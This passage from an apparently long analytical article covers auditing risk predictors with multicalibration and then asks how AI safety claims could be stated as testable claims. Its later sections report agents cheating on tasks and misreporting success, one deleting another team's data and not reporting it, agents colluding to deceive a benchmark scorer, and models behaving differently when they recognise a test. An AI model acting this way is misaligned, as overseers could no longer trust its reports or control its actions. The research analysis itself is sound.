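A test's advantage weights a group's error by the group's size, so a group that makes up 1% of the population can contribute at most 0.01 to the advantage. The model could still pass if it predicted a risk of 0 for everyone in this group and all of them returned to hospital.

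Measuring the error within each group fixes this. An average error of 0.02 in a group that makes up 1% of the population gives an advantage of only 0.0002, and by the formula above, estimating every advantage that precisely across the whole population would take about 530 million records. Averaging over the group's members alone takes 53,000 records. An auditor who can't sample directly from the group would need a random sample of about 5.3 million people to include that many members. The same problem arises within a group if few of its members have predictions in a particular range.

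Some groups are too small to test. If the region discharges 100,000 patients in six months, a 1% group has 1,000 members, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees its estimates only to within 0.15. If 10% of those members return, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.04. An auditor can publish a margin of error for each group, and should report groups that are too small as untested, not as passed.

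Researchers often accept larger errors in small groups. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) allow an average squared error of up to α divided by the group's share of the population. If α is 0.0004, the typical error can be 0.02 in the whole population but 0.2 in a group that makes up 1% of it.

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* uses a stricter rule. Its algorithm corrects predictions until the error is at most 0.01 in every combination of patient group and prediction range that contains at least 0.1% of the sample. The groups include intersections such as Asian women. The error limit applies to the data the algorithm uses. To estimate the error for new patients to within 0.01 with 95% confidence in just one of the smallest combinations, an auditor would need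 about 22,000 records from it, by Hoeffding's inequality. Getting that many would take a random sample of about 22 million patients.

### Who chooses the groups

No imperfect predictor can pass an audit on every possible group, so someone has to choose which groups to audit. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, mostly by attributes such as race, sex and age. They left out groups with less than 0.5% of the data because correction algorithms tend to overfit them.

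Tax, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta (2025) note in *MCGrad* that practitioners often struggle to name the groups that need protection, and that the list can change with law or policy. Their method, a form of multicalibration gradient boosting, requires only features, such as age and country.

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups that matter for outside reasons, such as people asking medical questions, from groups that are useful only because they reveal errors. An auditor needs both kinds. The developer should not choose the groups alone, since it may know where its model performs badly. Extra tests need few extra records, so the health authority could invite proposals from patients, doctors and critics, and include every group large enough to measure.

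### Wrong and missing records

The tests compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose patients in a border district often return to a hospital outside the region, so the register misses half of their returns. If 20% of them return, the register shows 10%. A model that predicts 10% for everyone in the district passes, while a model that correctly predicts 20% appears off by 10 percentage points. More records from the same register cannot reveal the mistake. The auditor would need another source, such as a survey of former patients.

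Mistakes in recorded group membership can hide real prediction errors. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the predictions are 0.10 too low in A and 0.10 too high in B. If the records put a random 20% of each group in the other, the measured error in each group falls to 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

Sometimes an auditor can see outcomes only for selected people. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Suppose 100 applicants have a predicted repayment probability of 0.7, and 70 of them would repay. Loan officers interview all 100 and approve 50, of whom 42 repay. The recorded repayment rate is 84%, so the predictions look 14 points too low even though they are right for the applicants as a whole. The auditor can correct for selection by reweighting the records if approval depended only on recorded features, but not if it depended on the interview.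 The bank could also approve a small random sample of applicants and use their outcomes for the audit.

Correcting a predictor may not always require clean labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tested corrections that used only weak labels, which carry less information about the outcome. They could improve predictors trained on clean labels, and were especially useful for those trained on weak labels, which usually started with larger errors. An auditor would still want some clean labels to check whether the weak ones are less reliable in some groups than in others.

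### Repeated audits on the same records

If a model fails, the developer will probably change it and submit it again. The calculation of 53,000 records assumes that nobody used those records to choose the model, which may no longer be true after a resubmission. In the extreme case, a developer who sees all the outcomes can submit a model that has memorised them, which will pass perfectly but may be useless for new patients.

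The damage depends on how much the auditor reveals. Suppose the auditor says only "fail" until a model passes. When the developer builds the twentieth model, they have learned from the records only that the first nineteen failed. Running 1,000 tests on each of the twenty models is therefore equivalent to running 20,000 tests fixed in advance, which requires about 68,000 records.

If the auditor also names the test with the largest error after each failure, there are 1,000 possible answers each time, and the developer may respond differently to each one. The union bound then has to cover about 1,000²⁰ tests, which raises the number of records needed to about 709,000. Using fresh records for all twenty audits would take about 1.4 million for the same overall confidence. An auditor can therefore give developers useful feedback and still reuse records, but has to plan for it from the start.

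Hansen and colleagues tested a related shortcut, correcting a model with the same data that trained it. On a dataset of mortgage applications, this mostly worked about as well as holding data back. On a dataset of credit card defaults, it increased the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. A neural network can fit its training data so closely that its errors on those data no longer reflect the errors it will make on new cases.

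### Medical risk scores

In an early large study, *Addressing Bias in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2021), Barda, Yona and colleagues applied two standard medical scores to the records of more than a million patients each. The scores were the Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict heart disease and stroke, and FRAX, which predicts bone fractures. The researchers defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups.

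They then applied an adapted version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm and compared average predictions with average outcomes in each group. The variance of this measure across groups fell by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score, which means the standard deviation fell by about 89% and 76%. These results cover only group averages, as in multiaccuracy, so errors at different risk levels within a group could still cancel out.

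The improvement can also carry over to a new population. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, corrected models for intersecting groups in one population and tested the models in another. One experiment changed the place and time, and the other simulated the effects of migration. On average, the correction reduced the mean error in the new populations by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%. This agrees with the theory of universal adaptability.

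Retraining a model without correcting it for groups may leave it miscalibrated for some of them. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* took a model that predicts prolonged opioid use and tested it on records from a different health system. The model underestimated risk when its predictions were low and overestimated it when they were high. Retraining improved the model's overall ranking of patients, but calibration errors persisted among people with severe illnesses or earlier exposure to opioids.

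In other cases, a simple overall correction helps most groups. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* studied a model in use at a New York health system. Logistic recalibration, which adjusts every prediction with the same two-parameter formula, improved calibration overall and across patient subgroups. When groups have much of their error in common, a single correction for all of them can remove that shared part.

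### Does correction beat ordinary training?

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times to find out when they help. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and medical care, and four datasets of images or text. They mainly measured a smoothed version of ECE in the group where it was largest.

On the tabular data, multicalibration algorithms usually helped simple neural networks little or not at all. Networks, random forests and logistic regression were usually well calibrated within the groups after ordinary training. The main exception was the mortgage dataset, where the algorithms reduced the error in the worst group by 0.03 to 0.07. Models that started out poorly calibrated, such as support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, almost always improved by 0.05 or more. But isotonic regression, which adjusts predictions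 without changing their order and ignores groups, often did nearly as well.

On images and text, the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the error in the worst group in five of six cases. For a model that detects cancer in images of tissue, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a model that detects toxic comments, the algorithm reduced the error from 0.06 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

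On the mortgage data, the correction setting that gave the best calibration in the worst group held back 40% of the training data and reduced accuracy by about 2%. The correction algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings, and searching for good ones could take hours. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying ordinary calibration first and checking whether the error in the worst group is then acceptable.

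Hansen and colleagues repeated their tabular experiments with a second set of groups and reached largely the same conclusions. Both times, they measured error on the same groups they had corrected the models for, so these experiments do not show whether the gains extend to groups they had not specified.

### Groups that nobody named

Tax and colleagues tested this on 11 public datasets by comparing four ways of correcting a logistic regression model. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and the method of Jin and colleagues received a list of fewer than 15 named groups, while MCGrad received only the features. Tax and colleagues then measured the error in the named groups and in a much larger collection of groups generated from combinations of features.

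| Method | Average reduction in error, named groups | Average reduction in error, generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad (Tax and colleagues) | 54% | 56.1% |
| Single ensemble of small trees (Jin and colleagues) | 51% | 11.9% |
| Original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression, without groups | 16% | 9.6% |

Correcting the predictions for named groups therefore did little for groups that were not named. MCGrad's gains extended to those groups, and it had the lowest error of any method on 10 of the 11 datasets. But the unnamed groups were combinations of features that MCGrad could use, so the experiment gives no evidence that it would help a group that the recorded features cannot identify.

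The measure behind these percentages divides each group's error by the amount that chance alone would typically produce, so it shows how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, not how large the error is. Tax and colleagues note that an error of 0.05 could be twice the chance level in one dataset and 20 times the chance level in another. Some of the improvement may have come from replacing logistic regression with a more flexible model, since MCGrad's trees reduced the average log loss by 10.4%.

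Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. The existing versions of these models used Platt scaling, a standard calibration method that ignores groups. In live comparisons on 27 of the models, the version with MCGrad did significantly better on 24. On another Meta platform, MCGrad improved the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models and the ECE of 86%.

MCGrad also made some models worse. ECE rose by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth of the 120 models, and by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth of 65 models in a later trial. Engineers examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and testing on clearly different populations. These production results measure performance over the whole population, so they show that MCGrad is commercially useful but not how well it works for each group.

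### Confidence scores for language models

A language model's confidence can be correct on average even if the model is right about state capitals and wrong about academic citations. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, tried to correct this in four small language models on six sets of questions. They asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "True" as a first confidence score. They formed groups by either clustering similar questions or having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it concerned mathematics.

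Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration, which ignores groups. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, ordinary calibration lowered the average squared error of the confidence scores from 0.305 to 0.228. The researchers' best multicalibration method lowered it to 0.225, but a version closer to the original algorithm overfitted and reached only 0.252. They limited overfitting by correcting larger sets of answers at a time and stopping when the error on held-out data no longer fell.

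Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration within MMLU's actual subjects, after forming groups from the yes-or-no questions. Their method improved calibration in 15 of 16 subjects. In law, the typical error fell from about 36 percentage points to 9, but the correction that ignored groups reduced it to 10. Calibration improved in subjects that the algorithm had not used as groups, though grouping contributed little to the improvement. The researchers warn that their guarantees require new questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and do not hold for prompts designed to cause errors.

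Other kinds of groups can reveal more. In October 2026, Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers from Qwen3-8B by features of the reasoning it writes before answering, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or considers several plausible answers. In an example from computer security, answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But when the model had considered several plausible answers, it was right only 50% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the other answers. The example included fewer than 100 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

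The table shows the average squared error on four sets of questions, after corrections that used different groups.

| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
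| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Correcting all the answers together again gave most of the improvement, but here the groups added more. Compared with correcting all answers together, using the reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics on all four sets, even though the algorithm never saw the topics. This is probably because the errors had similar causes in different subjects. For example, when the model expressed uncertainty, its confidence tended to be too high whatever the question was about. The written reasoning need not reflect how the model reached its answer, as long as it helps to predict errors. The method still needs labelled answers representative of those it will be used on, and each corrected predictor worked best on the question set used to correct it.

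A model's confidence may be reliable in one language but not in another. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared models' answers in English with their answers to the same questions in other languages. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. A user who chose a confidence threshold to get 95% accuracy in English would therefore tend to get lower accuracy in other languages.

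Choosing a new threshold for each language required labelled answers in that language. Accuracy on new questions was 93.7% with 50 labelled answers and 94.9% with 500. The higher thresholds also excluded many more answers. At 95% accuracy, models could answer 85% of the questions in English, but only 73% on average across languages and 60% in Tamil. Recalibrating the confidence scores separately for each language, with the same 500 answers, reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Recalibration could not restore the lost coverage, because confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the other languages.

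## Can a safety claim about an AI system be stated this way?

An auditor can check predictions against recorded outcomes. A claim about an AI system's behaviour, such as "this model does not cheat on tasks", can be stated as a claim of indistinguishability only if someone specifies a reference distribution, a test class, a level of access and a tolerance. Cheating here means reward hacking, which is passing a task's checks while violating its intent.

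In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest cheating rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

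A natural reference is an imaginary agent that never cheats. A test that outputs 1 when the agent cheats never outputs 1 on this imaginary agent, so the test's advantage equals the real agent's cheating rate.

| Choice | What the tracker provides | What "does not cheat on tasks" would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | An ideal agent that never cheats, on 25 scenarios | Tasks that represent the model's real use |
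| Test class | Checks for cheating in those scenarios | Checks for every kind of cheating that matters |
| Access | Gray Swan runs the agent and examines what it did | Evidence that the agent behaves the same outside tests |
| Tolerance | None, only a measured rate with a margin of error | The highest acceptable rate |

### What 25 scenarios support

The tracker is good evidence of large differences between models on its own scenarios, but weaker evidence of small ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%.

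Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Repeating a scenario improves the estimate for that scenario but gives no information about others. If Gray Swan added one scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated, the model's average would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%.

An average can also hide where the cheating happens, just as overall calibration can hide errors within groups. A rate of 4% could come from an agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in a single scenario and never in the other 24. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a different benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, but nearly all of the cheating occurred in two environments.

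The tracker does not measure how often a model cheats at work, because its scenarios are not a random sample of anyone's tasks. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8% of the situations that resemble these scenarios and nowhere else. It would cheat on 8 of every 100,000 real tasks if one task in 100 resembles them, and on 800 if every task does.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete. The random error in the 2% figure is about 0.3 percentage points either way. However, the sessions came from one public dataset and the traffic of Zhang's organisation, Transluce, so the rate may differ for other users.

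All these figures also depend on recognising cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants cheats in tasks so that software can detect them. The US standards agency NIST describes its cheating figures as detections by its current tool, not absolute claims about any model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. False alarms also matter when rates are low. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs would give an agent that never cheats a worse score than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

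*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the broader inference stated in its title. As some evidence for it, Faisal cites Anthropic research published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. A high cheating rate is therefore a warning about other settings, but it does not follow that a low rate guarantees good behavior there.

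### No record of safe behaviour

A predictor of hospital readmission can be checked against records of which patients returned, but a safety claim about an AI system has no such reference, because nobody has records of what a safe system would have done in millions of conversations.

An ideal agent that never does some specified thing can serve as the reference only for behaviour someone has thought to specify. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and describe it as a new form of reward hacking, so a list of known misbehaviours would not have included it.

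A developer could instead compare a new model with an older one that has an acceptable record. Passing would show only that the new model is no worse. The class would also have to be limited to tests for harm, since a test of general ability would distinguish the two whenever the new model was better. The developer could also compare the new model with skilled professionals, but they cut corners too.

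For some work, human judges cannot reliably tell good behaviour from bad, which is the problem AI debate is meant to solve. A model with a hidden backdoor may also match the reference behaviour perfectly until the trigger appears.

### Failures too rare to observe

Suppose each independent run fails with probability r. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n clean runs, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that r is at most about 3/n. Showing that a failure occurs at most once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 clean runs. At that rate, a product used in a billion conversations could fail 10,000 times.

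Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent evidence about other scenarios. Even if an agent never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, it might cheat every time in up to 11% of the full set they were chosen from.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast a model's failure rates before its release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model.

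This design comes close to specifying all four choices. The reference distribution is real use after release, the graders are the tests, and the developer can run the model on any conversation. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers set a threshold in advance, predicting that none would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

Most forecasts for three models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the worst case, the researchers forecast 1.7 instances of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of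 this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

Outside auditors usually cannot access private conversations, but they can still apply a rougher version of the method. Using a public collection of older chats increased the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

The method still cannot reliably find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10 million would take about 30 million conversations without a failure.

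One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then weight the results by how common those conversations are. Suppose 1% of conversations concern dangerous subjects. If 30,000 runs on these produce no failures, their failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, so they contribute at most one failure per million conversations overall. Random sampling would need 3 million runs without a failure for a bound that low. However, the 30,000 runs give no information about the other 99% of conversations.

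*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways of estimating probabilities too small for random sampling to measure. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output, then correcting for the search, worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores. Both methods beat random sampling, but the experiments used only small models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the sample. Its forecasts held up for up to 1,000 times more queries than the researchers had tested. Such extrapolation assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones.

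### When others choose the inputs

Attackers violate that assumption. In a public Gray Swan contest in November 2026, people tried to get models to break their rules. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, someone making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

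Other AI agents can change a model's inputs too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate among agents tested alone would therefore be a poor guide to how they behave in a team.

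Faisal describes a case from July 2026. During a cybersecurity benchmark, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Testing one agent at a time could not have measured this group behavior.

### The model as distinguisher

A test of a model's behaviour is informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Here the model is the distinguisher, and the two sources are test situations and real ones.

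Consider a program that runs the model on a situation and outputs 1 if the model cheats. Its advantage in distinguishing tests from real use is the difference between the model's cheating rates in the two. If no distinguisher of that size has an advantage above a, the rate in real use is within a of the rate in tests. With a = 0.01, a rate of 0.8% in tests would mean a rate of at most 1.8% in real use. The same argument justifies replacing true random bits with the output of a pseudorandom generator in any efficient program. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses a measure of the same form as the advantage, the Safety Validity Gap, which is the difference in a safety score between two matched contexts, one of which looks more like a test.

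Researchers have mostly measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues built the first dedicated benchmark in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated it with newer tests and more varied examples of real use.

Both benchmarks score how test-like each transcript seems and report the area under the ROC curve. If no cutoff for the score gave an advantage above a, the area could be at most 1 − (1 − a)²/2. So if the area is A, some cutoff has an advantage of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). The table uses this formula for the two benchmarks. For Williams and colleagues' results, the advantage is the difference between two percentages.

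| Sources compared | Detector | Result | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and real use (Needham and colleagues, 2025) | Best of nine models | Area 0.83 | At least 0.42 |
| The same, for agents' transcripts only | Best of nine models | Area 0.95 | At least 0.68 |
| Tests and real use (Li and colleagues, 2026) | Weakest of 12 models | Area 0.76 | At least 0.31 |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 12 | Area 0.89 | At least 0.53 |
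| Standard tests and real chats (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | Flagged 98.9–100% of tests and 5.38% of real chats | 0.94–0.95 |
| Simulated and real chats (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | Flagged 5.12% of simulated and 5.38% of real chats | 0.003 |

The benchmarks used different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does not by itself show progress. But Li and colleagues found that the newest model from each of the three leading US companies did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

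The measurements depend on how researchers question the models. Li and colleagues found that asking every model the same questions could understate the area by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts, since all the models tested rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini. As with any search for a distinguisher, a low result may only mean that researchers missed a better one.

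Standard tests are so easy to recognise that the theoretical bound is useless for them. Simulated chats come much closer to real ones, but even an advantage of 0.003 is 300 in 100,000, far more than the rate of calculator hacking. For rare failures, a safety claim therefore needs both evidence that the model cannot recognise the simulation and a direct check after release.

Simulating an agent's work is harder because the agent uses tools that respond to its actions. Williams and colleagues tested a detector based on GPT-5.4 on pairs of endings to coding sessions, one real and one simulated. The detector mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases at first, and in 49.5% once the simulator had better information about the code and tools. The detector's advantage fell from about 0.77 to 0.01.

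### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it or changing its behaviour, and it may also act differently without saying why. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learn about evaluations in training, even when they never mention being tested.

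Some experiments change a model's belief about whether it is being tested and observe how its behaviour changes. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes how removing remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common, while inserting them made it less common. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar finding by Anthropic that suppressing one of a model's internal representations of being tested moderately increased misbehaviour.

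peralice added one sentence to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These are gaps of 0.27 and 0.04. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

The effect can also go the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six of their models behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Giving it a correct description of what the evaluation measured improved its results considerably, and giving it a wrong one worsened them. Some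 of the gap may therefore come from models misunderstanding what a test is for.

A model's behavior can depend heavily on what it believes about its grader. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 on documents that gave them opposite beliefs about this. Each copy had to promise not to edit a file and then do a task that required editing it. The copy that believed its grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for the copy that believed its grader rewarded honesty.

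Developers do not always publish the size of such effects. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

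When a model recognises that it is being tested, an evaluator may have no result to report. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Awareness also affects tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

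### Safety cases, company frameworks and laws

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists four kinds of argument: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system can be trusted not to cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first two need strong tests of ability and testing by determined attackers, while the third depends on the model behaving the same in tests and in use. The setting corresponds to the reference distribution, but a safety case need not give a numerical tolerance.

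Company frameworks mostly set levels of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) names the evaluations the company used to assess "High" and "Critical" capability in areas such as biology. Those evaluations amount to a test class for what a model can do, but a claim about how often the model causes harm would need different tests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will also require published frameworks, with incident reports due within 72 hours. *Illinois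 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

None of these duties includes a test class or a tolerance. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating advanced AI but is not releasing it publicly, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes either one.

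If companies had to state all four choices, the Illinois auditors would have something definite to check. Otherwise, they may be able to confirm only that a company followed its own procedures. Specific claims are also useful because they can be refuted, unlike vague ones such as "our model rarely misuses its tools". The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 was refuted after release, and the researchers could then look for the cause.

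The main objection is that a number can make a claim look more certain than the evidence justifies. A rate of 0.8% looks precise even though it comes from 25 scenarios. A legal limit on such a rate would also encourage developers to train models for the listed tests. A model that cheats less when told it is in a benchmark might meet the limit only in benchmarks. For catastrophes, any acceptable tolerance would be far too small to test, so the number would come almost entirely from assumptions.

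This objection is strongest for rare or deliberate harm and weakest for common behaviour that graders can recognise. Williams and colleagues have already published forecasts of such behaviour and checked them. A law could require all four entries for every claim and still allow "not established" as the tolerance. For a catastrophic risk, the company would then have to rely openly on other evidence, such as how quickly people can shut the system down and what limits there are on what it can reach.
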